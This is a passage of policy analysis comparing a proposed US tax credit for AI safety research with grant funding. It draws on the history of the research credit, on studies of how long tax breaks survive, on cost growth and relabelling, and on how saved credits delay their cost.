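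Even if companies expected each renewal, they could not necessarily count on the credit for a long project. Congress had to renew it six times between 2006 and 2015. If each renewal independently had a 95% chance, the chance of all six was about 74%. Companies also had to guess the terms, since a renewal could change the rate or the base.

Chang's results weaken a common criticism of retroactive renewals. Michel calls them a windfall because Congress can't encourage investments that companies have already made. But a company confident of a retroactive renewal could have taken the credit into account while it was expired. The renewal would be a pure windfall only for companies that had ignored the credit when planning their research.

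Chang nevertheless favours permanent law for policies that Congress will probably keep renewing. Temporary provisions take up time in Congress, encourage lobbying, add to companies' compliance costs and make their profits harder to forecast. These problems arise even when everyone correctly expects an extension.

### A permanent credit and a smaller subsidy

The 2015 act protected companies from the expiry of the research credit, but not from changes to other tax breaks for research. Since 1954, companies had been able to deduct research costs immediately. That deduction was permanent throughout the decades when the credit was temporary, yet it was the one Congress cut back in 2017.

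The 2017 tax law spread deductions for domestic research over five years and for foreign research over fifteen, starting in 2022. The change raised revenue within the ten-year budget window, which helped offset the cost of the law's tax cuts, and the delay gave companies four years to persuade Congress to repeal the change.

Many business leaders and policymakers expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. In January 2024 the House passed a bill that would have restored immediate deductions for domestic research and expanded the child tax credit. It failed in the Senate that August. As in 1992 and 2006, a popular research provision was delayed because of the package that contained it.

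The effect on a company's tax bill could be much larger than the credit. The company in the earlier example had $200 million of income before research costs, $100 million of domestic research and a $10 million credit. Under the old rules it paid $13.1 million in tax. The 2017 law treated research spending as if it occurred halfway through the year, so the company could deduct only 10% of its costs in the first year. It still received the full credit, but its tax for 2022 rose to $29.9 million.

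Most of the increase came from delayed tax savings rather than permanently lost ones, but companies appear to have responded strongly. Research spending fell by 11% at the most research-intensive companies, according to SIEPR's *American innovation got slammed by the “temporary” end of a key tax*, an article on research by Rebecca Lester of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Companies had correctly expected Congress to keep renewing the credit, but it did not save the deduction in time, as some of them had expected.

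The 2025 tax law restored immediate deductions for domestic research from the 2025 tax year, but not for foreign research. Companies could also deduct any domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they had not yet deducted, either all in 2025 or over two years. Small businesses could apply the new rule to those earlier years.

If the company in the example had spent $100 million on research in each of the three years, it would have deducted only $90 million of the $300 million by the end of 2024. Deducting the other $210 million in 2025 would save it $44.1 million in tax. Like a retroactive renewal of the credit, this relief came after companies had made their research decisions. The restored deduction has no expiry date, but Congress could still reduce it, as it did in 2017 with the earlier deduction, which had no expiry date either.

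A permanent safety credit would face the same risk. Congress could leave its rate at 25% and still make safety research more expensive by delaying the deduction for researchers' salaries.

### Would a safety credit survive as long?

The research credit's history shows that a sunset does not reliably end a tax break or make Congress evaluate it. It can't show how often tax breaks survive, because researchers and lobbyists pay more attention to a credit that lasted for decades than to one that disappeared. Congress did let the tax breaks for ethanol and other alcohol fuels, which dated back to 1978, expire after 2011. GAO had found that the ethanol credits did not increase consumption, because a separate federal mandate already required the use of renewable fuel. The same criticism would apply to a safety credit combined with compulsory testing.

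The history also doesn't show that the research credit survived because it was a tax break. Both parties and thousands of companies across many industries supported it, and a grant programme with the same supporters might have lasted too. The NSF has depended on yearly appropriations since the early 1950s and still exists.

A tax credit can also survive without keeping its original terms. Like the research credit, the orphan drug credit was temporary at first. It became permanent in 1997, but Congress halved its rate in 2017.

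A safety credit would start with far fewer claimants than the research credit. A few large AI developers could afford to lobby for it, but most members of Congress would not have one in their state or district. Congress might therefore renew the credit only as part of a package of more popular tax breaks. If that package were late, a developer would have to decide whether to keep paying for safety research without knowing whether Congress would cover the lapse retroactively.

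## Does being hidden help a subsidy survive?

The research credit outlasted seventeen end dates, but one example can't show whether tax breaks generally last longer than spending programmes. Political scientists have therefore compared the lifespans of many programmes. The two main theories predict opposite results. One is that tax breaks last because voters don't notice the cost, and the other is that Congress can easily abolish them because few people would notice they were gone.

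### The hidden welfare state

Stanley Surrey, who coined the term "tax expenditures" in 1967, thought their obscurity protected them. *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending* (Clarke and Fox, 2015) quotes his 1973 complaint that they "seem almost to live a life of their own, undisturbed and unexamined". The political scientist Christopher Howard developed the idea in *The Hidden Welfare State* (1997), which covers US tax breaks with social purposes such as housing and pensions. He found that citizens, policymakers and even scholars of social policy mostly overlooked these tax breaks.

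The political scientist Suzanne Mettler argues in *The Submerged State* (2011) that industries know exactly what a tax break is worth to them and organise to defend it, while the general public stays quiet because it doesn't see the government's role.

Suppose a safety credit costs $100 million a year and five AI developers share it equally. Each gets $20 million, which is enough to justify hiring lobbyists. The credit costs about 30 cents per person in the United States, so few voters have a reason to object. But a grant programme of the same size would cost them just as little, and its recipients would also want to keep it. The theory therefore depends on a yearly public vote being more visible than a confidential tax return.

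Tax breaks may also appeal to a wider range of politicians. In *Tax Expenditures: A Brief Introduction*, updated for 2025, Howard points out that supporters can present tax breaks as either tax cuts or spending programmes, which helps win support even when the parties are far apart. Christopher Faricy of Syracuse University said on a Niskanen Center podcast that both parties use the popularity of tax breaks to send money to unpopular groups in their coalitions. A party that wanted to subsidise large AI companies might therefore prefer a credit.

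Mettler tested part of the theory in an experiment. Americans became less supportive of the mortgage interest deduction, and of a tax credit for retirement saving, after they learned that most of the benefit went to people with high incomes. The same people gave their opinions before and after reading this, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. But if the effect is real, a safety credit could lose support once people learned that a few wealthy companies claimed most of it.

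### The same benefit as cash or as a tax break

Clarke and Fox, then law students at Yale, tested whether people prefer a benefit when it comes through the tax code. They used Google Consumer Surveys, which asked internet users a single question before letting them read an article or other paid content. Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody could compare the cash benefit with the tax break.

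The first questions, asked in November 2013, included one about $1,000 for every family to help with rent and one about $1,000 for every disabled person. In the tax versions, anyone who owed less than $1,000 in tax would get the rest in cash, so the benefit was worth the same in both versions. Other questions asked about the existing deduction for mortgage interest and a cash payment that would replace it. Between 467 and 632 people answered each question in the table.

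| Benefit | Support as cash | Support as tax break | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each family's rent | 24.1% | 33.9% | 9.8 points |
| $1,000 for each disabled person | 29.7% | 40.2% | 10.5 points |
| Help with mortgage interest | 25.5% | 67.5% | 42.0 points |
| Help with mortgage interest, with its $100 billion cost stated | 20.0% | 56.2% | 36.1 points |

The difference of about ten points is the more reliable finding. The mortgage questions compared an existing deduction with a new cash programme, so some people may have opposed the change itself. The two mortgage benefits also differed in value for some homeowners, because a deduction saves more for people who pay higher tax rates.

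Misunderstanding did not seem to be the reason people preferred the tax version. When Clarke and Fox offered "a $1,000 refundable tax credit" for rent without explaining how it worked, support was 35.1%, almost the same as with the explanation. Calling the benefit a "tax expenditure" made no difference either.

Some people seem to think that tax breaks cost less. In September 2014, Clarke and Fox asked about 1,800 people how much a $6 billion programme for blind people would increase the deficit. "A lot" was the answer of 36.9% when the programme paid cash and 31.5% when it reduced taxes, although both questions stated the same cost. That gap is about half as large as the gap in support for the other benefits, so beliefs about cost may not fully explain the difference in support.

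When people imagined receiving $1,000 themselves, 43% chose a cheque, 20% chose a tax credit of the same value and 37% were indifferent. The preference for tax breaks appears when people judge a public policy, and it may partly reflect how they see the recipients. In an earlier experiment by the legal scholar Edward Zelinsky, law students were more willing to call firefighters volunteers if the firefighters received a tax exemption than if they received a payment.

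Other studies have found the same preference, but its strength varies. *Public Opinion, Policy Tools, and the Status Quo* (Bartels and Haselswerdt, 2015) found that Americans preferred tax breaks for mortgage interest, job training and parental leave. The preference was strongest where the government already used the tax code, weaker for unfamiliar programmes, and weakest where the government usually spent money directly. Conservatives strongly preferred tax breaks, and liberals shared this preference in two of the three areas. AI safety research is unfamiliar to most people, and the government has long paid for other research through grants, so calling the subsidy a tax credit might not increase support by ten points.

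Almost all this evidence concerns help for households. The experiment closest to a safety credit is an older one by the economist Steven Sheffrin, who asked 150 economics students about a $1 million investment subsidy for companies. The students rated a tax break and a payment about equally. But when a follow-up question said the credits would reduce the companies' taxes to zero, they strongly preferred the payment, although it would leave the companies with the same amount of money. Sheffrin concluded that people think companies ought to pay some tax.

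The result suggests that a safety credit could become unpopular if it helped a profitable AI developer avoid tax altogether, although economics students may not think about taxes as other people do. Applying the usual limit on business credits would reduce this risk, because the company would still pay about a quarter of its tax.

These experiments help explain why Congress creates tax breaks, but they are weaker evidence about how long tax breaks last. The people in the surveys had just read a description of the benefit, so it was not hidden from them. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center that polls taken when a law passes are not a very reliable guide to its future. He thinks organised groups usually matter more, because they understand a benefit even when it is buried in the tax code.

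Clarke and Fox also suggest that publishing more budget information can backfire. Surrey wanted governments to list their tax expenditures. The federal government and most states now do, yet tax expenditures continued to grow. If voters pay closer attention to the budget but still regard a tax break as cheaper than spending, politicians have a stronger reason to use the tax code.

### Who would defend a hidden subsidy?

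The opposite theory is that visible programmes are more likely to survive because they create their own supporters. People who receive Social Security see the payment and know where it comes from, so they vote and lobby to protect it. Political scientists call this positive policy feedback. If a subsidy is hard to see, fewer people learn that they benefit from it, and Congress can abolish it without much public protest.

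Members of Congress also have less reason to defend a subsidy if nobody thanks them for it. The public policy scholar Stuart Kasdin told the Niskanen Center that yearly appropriations offer the best opportunities to take credit, because there is new money each year and sometimes a new bridge or other project to open. He said mandatory spending offers fewer and the tax code offers the fewest. Kasdin sees President Trump's decision to put his name on government cheques as an attempt to get credit for a benefit that people might not otherwise have linked to him.

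A senator could visit a university laboratory that had won a federal grant for AI safety research and be photographed with its researchers. A credit on a developer's tax return would provide no comparable event. The company's tax department would know what the credit was worth, but many of its safety researchers might not know it existed.

### What Haselswerdt found

In *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (2014), Jake Haselswerdt, then at George Washington University, tested the theories on federal programmes that began between 1974 and 2003. Haselswerdt argues that tax breaks are more vulnerable than spending programmes, partly because each one reaches relatively few people.

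Haselswerdt's study covered 132 tax breaks and 1,953 spending programmes. The information on tax breaks came from GAO's 2005 report on tax expenditures, and the spending programmes came from a database that the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell had compiled. For each year, the data recorded whether each one still existed or Congress had eliminated it.

*Getting Rid of Tax Breaks is Not Impossible*, Haselswerdt's Scholars Strategy Network summary of his research, reports that after ten years a tax break was 4.3 times as likely to be eliminated as a spending programme. The figure is a prediction from a statistical model that accounts for political and economic conditions. If the ratio describes the risk in a single year, and a ten-year-old spending programme has a 1% chance of ending that year, a tax break of the same age has a chance of about 4.3%.

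Haselswerdt found that tax breaks were more vulnerable even after leaving out those abolished by the Tax Reform Act of 1986. That unusual law abolished many tax breaks at once, so it alone might have explained the result.

Even so, 68% of the 132 tax breaks still existed at the end of the period, which means Congress had eliminated about 42. That is a small number for estimating how the risk of elimination changes with age or differs between types of tax break, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure of 4.3.

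Haselswerdt suggests two explanations besides narrow reach. The first is that an interest group may find it harder to control the tax committees, Senate Finance and House Ways and Means, than a specialised committee. Farm groups can concentrate on the agriculture committees, while the tax committees hear from every industry and can cut one industry's tax break to pay for another's benefit. An AI developer asking them to protect a safety credit would compete with banks, manufacturers and drug companies.

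The second explanation is that few government officials defend tax breaks. An agency that runs a spending programme often wants to keep it because it supports the agency's budget and its employees' jobs. Officials at the Treasury and the IRS often dislike tax breaks, which reduce revenue and make their work harder. By this reasoning, NSF's staff would want to keep safety grants, but IRS staff might be glad to stop deciding what counts as safety research.

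Corporate tax breaks tended to disappear sooner than those for individuals. Itemised deductions, which mostly benefit people with high incomes, were more vulnerable than credits and exclusions that reduced taxes for large parts of the public. A theory of hidden corporate power would not predict this pattern. Historical case studies in Haselswerdt's doctoral dissertation, *The Politics of Tax Expenditures*, show that, at least in some cases, lawmakers cared more about avoiding public blame than about protecting a favoured industry.

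Haselswerdt's results conflict with Howard's and Mettler's less than they first appear to. Some of the best-known parts of the hidden welfare state, such as the mortgage interest deduction and the exclusion for employer health insurance, predate 1974 and so are not among the 132. They also benefit tens of millions of people. A large, old tax break for households could be very secure even if a newer one for a small industry is not. But the 1974 starting date also leaves out Social Security and other long-lived spending programmes, so it does not obviously favour either side.

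### Kasdin's opposite result

Kasdin (2018), in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, found that tax expenditures and mandatory programmes last longer than programmes that depend on yearly appropriations. This supports the older view that tax breaks are hard to remove, although Kasdin attributes the difference more to the yearly competition for appropriations than to public ignorance.

In the Niskanen Center interview, Kasdin also said that grants were more likely to end than other kinds of spending. Science programmes had shorter lives too, which surprised him because researchers need to plan ahead. Health and income support programmes were also shorter-lived, though their beneficiaries especially need to know what help they will get. Programmes with their own source of income, such as Social Security, lasted longer.

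Grants for AI safety research would belong to several of the less durable groups because they would be grants, fund science and depend on yearly appropriations. Kasdin's findings are so far the best evidence that a safety credit would last longer than an appropriated grant. But they do not show that every tax break outlasts every grant, and a credit for a handful of companies is not a typical tax expenditure.

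Haselswerdt grouped all spending programmes together while Kasdin separated discretionary from mandatory ones, but this probably does not explain their disagreement. Suppose 2% of discretionary programmes end each year, compared with 1% of tax breaks and 1% of mandatory programmes. Any mix of the two kinds of spending would end at a rate between 1% and 2%, so tax breaks would never look more vulnerable than spending. The combined rate could fall below the rate for tax breaks only if mandatory programmes were more durable than tax breaks and made up enough of the total. The disagreement more likely comes from differences in which programmes the two studies include or in their criteria for when a programme has ended.

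### Elections and party control

Both theories are about the form of the subsidy, but Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that a programme's chances of survival also depend heavily on how the party makeup of Congress has changed since the programme began. Its original supporters may have lost their seats, and the new majority may have little interest in keeping it.

Patashnik summarises their estimates for the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially. Over twenty years, about 15% of programmes end. A programme that survives its first decade becomes more likely to continue unchanged, perhaps because it has had time to build support.

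Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, also found that changes in party control and the President's budget request affected terminations. They surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then checked the results against OMB's budget data and programme ratings. The ratings, which came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool that OMB once used to judge how well programmes were working, did not seem to affect which programmes ended. If that is generally true, a safety subsidy's survival would be little evidence that it was making AI systems safer.

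How a law passes may also affect whether it survives. Patashnik cites *Congress in Reverse*, a book by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which finds that Congress is more likely to repeal a law if only one party voted for it. A law backed by the entire majority party is at greater risk than one backed by half of each party, even if both received a similar number of votes. The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the President signs it.

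This is a reason to be cautious about ARI's attempt to put its credit into the 2025 reconciliation package. A safety credit that one party passed this way might face a hostile majority a few years later, as the clean energy credits of 2022 did. A credit with sponsors in both parties might be more secure, even if it took longer to pass.

### When has a subsidy ended?

A small difference in what researchers count as the end of a programme can reverse their results. If a tax break has a 3% chance of ending each year and a spending programme has a 1% chance of outright termination, the tax break looks three times as fragile. But if major changes to the spending programme also count as endings, its annual chance of ending rises to 4–5%, and the tax break looks more durable.

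Researchers also have to decide what counts as a programme. NSF might end its grants for AI safety and give the money to another area of computer science. A study that followed the safety grants would record that they had ended, while one that followed NSF's main research account would record no change. Tax breaks have the same problem. If Congress repealed a separate safety credit but let companies claim a higher rate for safety research under Section 41, a study might record that the credit had ended although most of the subsidy continued.

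Temporary provisions are even harder to classify. The ethanol tax credits clearly ended when they expired after 2011 and did not return, even though Congress never voted to repeal them. It is less clear how to count the research credit's lapses, because Congress always brought the credit back.

The table applies five possible rules to the research credit. The first column of results covers the credit's history up to the end of 2003, when Haselswerdt's study period ends. The second continues to December 2015, when the credit became permanent.

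| What the researcher counts as an ending | 1981–2003 | 1981–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Any day on which the credit had lapsed, with each lapse counted once | 6 | 13 |
| A lapse that was still continuing on 1 October, when the fiscal year begins | 5 | 12 |
| A lapse that was still continuing on 31 December | 2 | 3 |
| A period for which companies never received the credit | 1 | 1 |
| A calendar year in which no research qualified | 0 | 0 |

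If a study stopped following a programme after its first ending, it would record the research credit as ending on 31 December 1985, after four and a half years, and would class one of the largest US business tax breaks as a short-lived failure. If it treated every renewal as a new programme, it would record seventeen temporary research credits, none lasting more than five years, followed by a permanent one.

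Under the last rule, the credit counts as never having ended. Companies never got the credit for research done from July 1995 through June 1996, but research in the first half of 1995 and the second half of 1996 did qualify, so yearly data would show a credit in both years.

A researcher relying on official lists of tax expenditures might also miss the lapses. For its list of provisions in law at the end of 2004, the Joint Committee on Taxation left out expired provisions unless they still had revenue effects connected with taxpayers' continuing activity. The President's budget used a similar rule in *Tax Expenditures FY2008*. While the research credit was expired, companies continued to do research and could use credits saved from earlier years, so the credit could easily have stayed on the lists throughout a lapse.

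The fairest rule would treat gaps in appropriations and lapses in tax credits the same way. NSF had no appropriation for 43 days in autumn 2025, but nobody would say it had ended and restarted. The research credit's shortest lapse, in summer 1997, was about two months. A study that counts the credit's gap but ignores NSF's will make tax breaks look more fragile than they are, and one that ignores both will miss the uncertainty each gap caused.

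Survival studies can also overlook cuts. Suppose Congress creates a credit and a grant programme that each provide $100 million in the first year. The credit provides the same amount every year until Congress repeals it after twelve years, for a total of $1.2 billion. The grant programme still exists then, but Congress has cut it by 15% every year, so it has paid out only about $572 million and its latest budget was less than $17 million. In a study that recorded only whether each subsidy still existed, the grant would appear more durable, although the credit had paid for more than twice as much research. Congress can also cut a credit without abolishing it, as it did when it halved the rate of the orphan drug credit.

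### A credit with a few large claimants

A safety credit would be a corporate tax break for a narrow purpose, which puts it in two of the groups that Haselswerdt found most vulnerable. The research credit was also a corporate tax break, but it had far more claimants to defend it.

Having few claimants could help a credit survive, because five companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than five thousand, and each has more to gain from the effort. Howard notes that most business tax expenditures cost less than $5 billion, so a small credit would not stand out.

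But the companies themselves would attract attention. Voters know the names of the largest AI developers, while they may not know that a tax break for industrial equipment exists or which manufacturers use it. A politician could easily attack the safety credit as a gift to those developers. The credit might therefore be conspicuous in an election campaign even if it were obscure in the budget, where JCT might not publish its cost. In that case lawmakers might want to avoid blame for it, as in Haselswerdt's case studies.

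A permanent credit could still have an advantage before anyone attacked it, because it needs no yearly vote. Kasdin's results suggest that this advantage matters, but Haselswerdt's suggest that it may not be enough to protect a narrow tax break once Congress is looking for revenue. Neither study compares narrow corporate tax credits with science grants. The figure of 4.3 comes from comparing an average tax break with a varied group of spending programmes, so it isn't an estimate of how much longer NSF's safety grants would last than a safety credit.

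A safety credit would have a better chance of surviving if more people depended on it. ARI's proposal would let the Treasury consult NIST about what counts as safety research, which might give NIST officials some interest in keeping the credit. If the credit covered payments to universities and independent testing companies, they would also have a reason to defend it. Patashnik describes how broad support helped Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hospitals, insurers and state governors came to have a stake in it, so patients were not its only defenders.

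Patashnik also finds that policies last longer when they persuade companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. A company that has built a factory because of a tax credit will fight to keep the credit. Safety research may tie a developer to a subsidy less strongly, because the developer can move its researchers and processors to other work fairly quickly. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. A developer that could disband a subsidised team as easily might not try hard to save the subsidy.

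## Do credits grow without a decision to spend more?

A credit that survives can also become much more expensive, because its cost depends on how much companies claim. The U.S. Treasury estimates that the research credit cost $36.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and will cost $60.0 billion in 2035 if Congress leaves the law unchanged. Congress would have to vote for the money before an appropriated programme's annual budget could rise by the same amount, about $24 billion.

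### The cost since 2001

The table uses five editions of the official list of tax expenditures. For each edition, it shows the research credit's cost at the time and the cost officials then expected for fiscal 2025. The 2001 figure comes from an OMB budget volume, and the 2024 figures come from the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2026* (2024).

| Edition | Cost at the time, $ billion | Forecast for fiscal 2025, $ billion |
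|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.1 (fiscal 2001) | – |
| 2018 | 11.5 (fiscal 2017) | 18.7 |
| 2021 | 16.9 (fiscal 2020) | 24.1 |
| 2024 | 30.0 (fiscal 2024) | 31.9 |
| 2025 | 36.1 (fiscal 2025) | 36.1 |

The cost rose by about 4% a year from 2001 to 2017 and by about 15% a year from 2017 to 2025. Treasury expects it to grow by about 5% a year over the next decade, but its past forecasts have been too low. The 2018 edition of its forecasts put the 2025 cost at about half the current estimate.

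Part of that error came from changes in the law, which the forecasters do not try to predict. In 2001, for example, OMB expected the cost to fall to $1.2 billion by 2006 because the credit was due to end in June 2004, but Congress renewed it.

The $12.6 billion of credits that companies claimed for 2014 includes all the credits they earned that year, whether or not they owed enough tax to use them. The table shows the revenue the government lost in each fiscal year, including to credits from earlier years, so the $12.6 billion does not belong in this series.

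### More research, changed law or wider claims?

Between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024, the cost of the credit rose 2.6-fold. The main reason seems to be that companies did more research. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that business-funded research rose from about $360 billion in 2016 to about $710 billion in 2023. Those are roughly the right years to compare with fiscal 2017 and 2024, since companies settle much of their tax for one year during the next.

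The 2017 tax law also made the credit more expensive, although Congress did not raise the credit rate. Companies could keep their full research deduction if they took a credit reduced by the corporate tax rate. When the law cut that tax rate from 35% to 21%, the amount these companies kept from a $10 million credit rose from $6.5 million to $7.9 million. From 2022 they could keep the full $10 million.

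The table shows how much each change could have multiplied the cost if every company had previously taken the smaller credit.

| Change | Multiplies the cost by up to |
|---|---|
| More business-funded research | 1.97 |
| Corporate tax rate cut from 35% to 21% | 1.22 |
| No reduction in the credit from 2022 | 1.27 |
| All three together | about 3.0 |
| Actual increase, fiscal 2017 to 2024 | 2.6 |

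More research and changes in the law could therefore explain all of the increase. The calculation is rough, because some companies took the full credit and a smaller deduction even before 2022. The 2017 law also abolished a minimum tax that had stopped some companies from using their credits, but it reduced companies' tax bills, leaving them less tax to use credits against.

The totals show no sign that companies began claiming for much more of their existing work, but they can't rule it out. If a company started describing routine software maintenance as research in both its tax return and its answers to government surveys, the extra claims would look like real growth in research.

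In an earlier period, from 1990 to 2001, claims grew twice as fast as research paid for by companies and other non-federal sources, according to a National Science Foundation brief summarised by SSTI, a non-profit that promotes regional innovation. This may be partly because the credit applies only to spending above a base, so a rise in research can produce a larger percentage rise in the credit. At the 20% rate, a company with a $60 million base and $100 million of research earned a credit of $8 million. If its research rose by 10% to $110 million and its base stayed the same, its credit rose by 25% to $10 million.

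Congress also made the credit easier to claim, first with the alternative formula of 1996 and later with the simplified credit. In 2014 corporations claimed $7.8 billion under the simplified version, 73% more than under the regular one. The Congressional Research Service thinks this is partly because the simplified version is easier to calculate. Any growth from these formulas followed a vote, but Congress voted on how to calculate the credit and did not set a yearly sum.

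### Federally funded research

Federal research funding has followed a different path. The table uses Congressional Research Service data to show federally funded and business-funded research as percentages of gross domestic product (GDP).

| % of GDP | 1964 | 1981 | 2001 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded | 1.86 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Business-funded | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 2.56 |

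The research credit cost about 0.06% of GDP in both 2001 and 2017, then doubled to about 0.12% by 2025. Federally funded research barely kept pace with GDP from 2017 to 2025. If federal research funding had stayed at its 2001 share of GDP, it would have been about $22 billion higher in 2023.

This comparison fits the difference in procedure. Congress has to find room for research in each year's spending bills, whereas the credit grew automatically with business research. But the comparison does not show that the credit replaced direct funding. Most of the fall in the federal share since 1964 happened before the credit existed, and direct funding is still about five times as large as the credit. The federal figures also cover much more than grants, including weapons development and the government's own laboratories.

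### A safety credit over ten years

A safety credit could grow much faster than the research credit, because AI safety research is a small, young field. Suppose companies spend $2 billion on qualifying work in the credit's first year and increase that spending by 40% a year. The table compares the cost of a 25% credit on all of this spending, a 25% credit on only each year's increase, and a grant programme that starts at $0.5 billion and grows by 3% a year.

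| $ billion | Qualifying spending | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase alone | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Year 4 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Year 7 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| Year 10 | 41.3 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Ten-year total | 139.6 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The credit on all spending starts at the same cost as the grants but ends up almost 16 times as expensive. By Year 10 it costs more than the $8.75 billion Congress gave NSF for 2026. If Congress reduced companies' research deductions by the amount of the credit, as it does for the existing research credit, the net cost would be about a fifth lower.

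About two-thirds of the ten-year cost falls in the last three years, so the official estimate would depend heavily on the growth rate that JCT assumed. If JCT assumed 10% annual growth, it would score the credit at $8.0 billion over ten years. If spending actually grew by 40% a year, Congress would not have to offset the other $26.9 billion, because the budget rules apply only to new legislation.

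A credit on only the increase in spending costs less than a credit on all spending, and it costs nothing once spending stops growing. If companies' spending stayed at $41.3 billion in Year 11, the credit on all spending would still cost $10.3 billion. However, the credit on the increase gives companies only a weak incentive.

Growth of 40% a year for a decade is an assumption, and few industries grow that fast for that long. At 20% a year, the credit on all spending would cost $2.6 billion in Year 10, about four times as much as the grants.

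### Is that growth a problem?

Supporters of a credit could reply that they want this growth. In Year 10 companies would be doing $41.3 billion of safety research and paying for three-quarters of it themselves, while the grants would fall from a quarter of what companies spend to less than 2%. If AI systems became more dangerous and companies responded with more safety research, public support would increase without Congress having to act.

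This is a good argument if the credit causes enough of the growth. In Year 10, each dollar of credit produces at least a dollar of extra research only if companies would have spent no more than $31 billion without the credit.

The growth could also weaken the original case for the subsidy, which is that companies spend too little on safety. A developer that has increased its safety budget 20-fold may no longer need to be paid to do more, but that depends largely on how fast its other research grows. If a company initially spends a hundred times as much on capabilities as on safety, and both budgets grow by 40% a year, the ratio will be the same in Year 10, even though the credit will have become very expensive.

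### Relabelling

A company can also increase its credit by relabelling existing work. Companies already have this incentive under the research credit, which excludes a research department's overheads, wear and tear on property used for research, and general corporate overheads (U.S. Treasury, 2016). Excluded costs make up a quarter to a half of business research spending, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

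However, the wages of supervisors directly engaged in research do count. If a company reclassified $10 million of departmental administration as research supervision, it would earn another $1 million in credits at the usual effective rate of 10%, without running any more experiments.

A safety credit would add a second boundary, between safety research and other research. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on capabilities and $100 million on safety, and can't claim both credits for the same costs. If it described 1% of its capabilities research as safety research, it would double its safety claim. It would gain $25 million from the safety credit and lose $10 million from the research credit, leaving it $15 million better off.

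Some of this could happen without dishonesty, because the same work often serves both safety and commercial purposes. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can make a model refuse dangerous requests and also make it a better product. If a $1 billion training run includes such work, a company might reasonably attribute either 5% or 20% of the computing cost to safety. At a 25% credit rate, it would earn $12.5 million at the lower share and $50 million at the higher.

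Claims could also grow if companies rented computing power instead of using their own. The research credit covers rented computer time but not the cost of equipment that a company owns. If a safety credit followed the same rule, a developer could increase its claim by moving the same safety experiments from its own data centre to a cloud provider.

### The UK's research relief

HMRC, the UK tax authority, estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the country's research tax relief for 2020–21, or about £1.1 billion. The rate was about 24% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, which could pay cash to loss-making companies. HMRC's estimates had been far lower before it checked a random sample of claims, so the government had been losing much of this money without knowing it.

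These figures combine honest mistakes with fraud and do not measure relabelling separately. The UK also receives tens of thousands of claims a year, many from small companies, while a US safety credit might have only a handful of large claimants, and the IRS could examine all of them. But large companies also make claims that examiners reject, as the IRS's reviews of the research credit in the early 2000s showed. Examiners of a safety credit would have to judge what a piece of AI research was for, which is harder than checking whether it took place.

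### Broader categories

Companies can also ask the government to widen a credit. In 2022 Congress created a credit for investment in factories that make semiconductors or the equipment used to produce them. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support extending it to AI data centres, AI server makers, and suppliers of electricity grid equipment. The 2025 tax law had just raised the credit's rate from 25% to 35%, so a $10 billion data centre that qualified in full could receive a $3.5 billion credit.

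Congress would have to approve such an extension, and JCT would estimate its cost. But supporters could present it as an update to an existing credit, which may be easier to defend than a new subsidy for data centres.

The credit's expected cost is already rising. In 2024 the U.S. Treasury estimated that it would reduce revenue by $12.1 billion over fiscal 2026 to 2034, and a year later it raised that estimate to $23.1 billion. The higher credit rate explains less than half of the increase, because scaling the 2024 estimate in proportion to the rate gives only $16.9 billion.

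Officials can sometimes widen a credit without a vote. The Treasury's final rules for the semiconductor credit, published in October 2024, let makers of wafers for solar panels claim it. ARI's proposal for a safety credit would leave the Treasury and the IRS to define much of what qualifies. They would need that freedom because the field changes quickly, but each new category they accepted would add to the cost.

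### Credits that companies save for later

A credit can also reduce tax revenue long after the research is done, because companies can carry unused credits forward for up to 20 years. This matters for AI because many developers have made large losses.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on safety research in the first year of a 25% credit, raises its spending by 40% a year, and makes a loss in each of the first five years.

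| $ million | Credit earned | Credit used | Credits saved at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Year 2 | 350 | 0 | 600 |
| Year 3 | 490 | 0 | 1,090 |
| Year 4 | 686 | 0 | 1,776 |
| Year 5 | 960 | 0 | 2,736 |

During these five years the developer's credits do not reduce federal revenue. In Year 6, after deducting what it can of its past losses, the developer has $10 billion of taxable income and owes $2.1 billion in tax. Credits can offset about three-quarters of that, so the government loses almost $1.6 billion that year. The developer still has more than $1.1 billion of old credits for later years, as well as any new ones.

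The credit would look cheap if Congress reviewed it at the end of Year 5. If Congress then abolished it but let companies keep the credits they had earned, this developer could still use all $2.7 billion. OMB's 2001 figures show a similar delay for the research credit, which was due to end in June 2004. OMB still expected it to cost $2.7 billion in fiscal 2005 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2006, partly from companies filing their final claims and partly from credits they had saved.

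Saved credits can also fall outside the official estimate. JCT's score covers ten years, but a company could use a credit earned in Year 10 as late as Year 30. ARI's sunset would therefore stop companies from earning new credits after ten years, but saved credits could reduce federal revenue for up to 20 more.

A refundable credit would avoid most of this delay because the government would pay companies immediately. It would cost the government more, since some nonrefundable credits expire unused and money is worth more when it comes sooner. But Congress would see the cost while companies were still doing the research.

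### How growth led to a cut in the orphan drug credit

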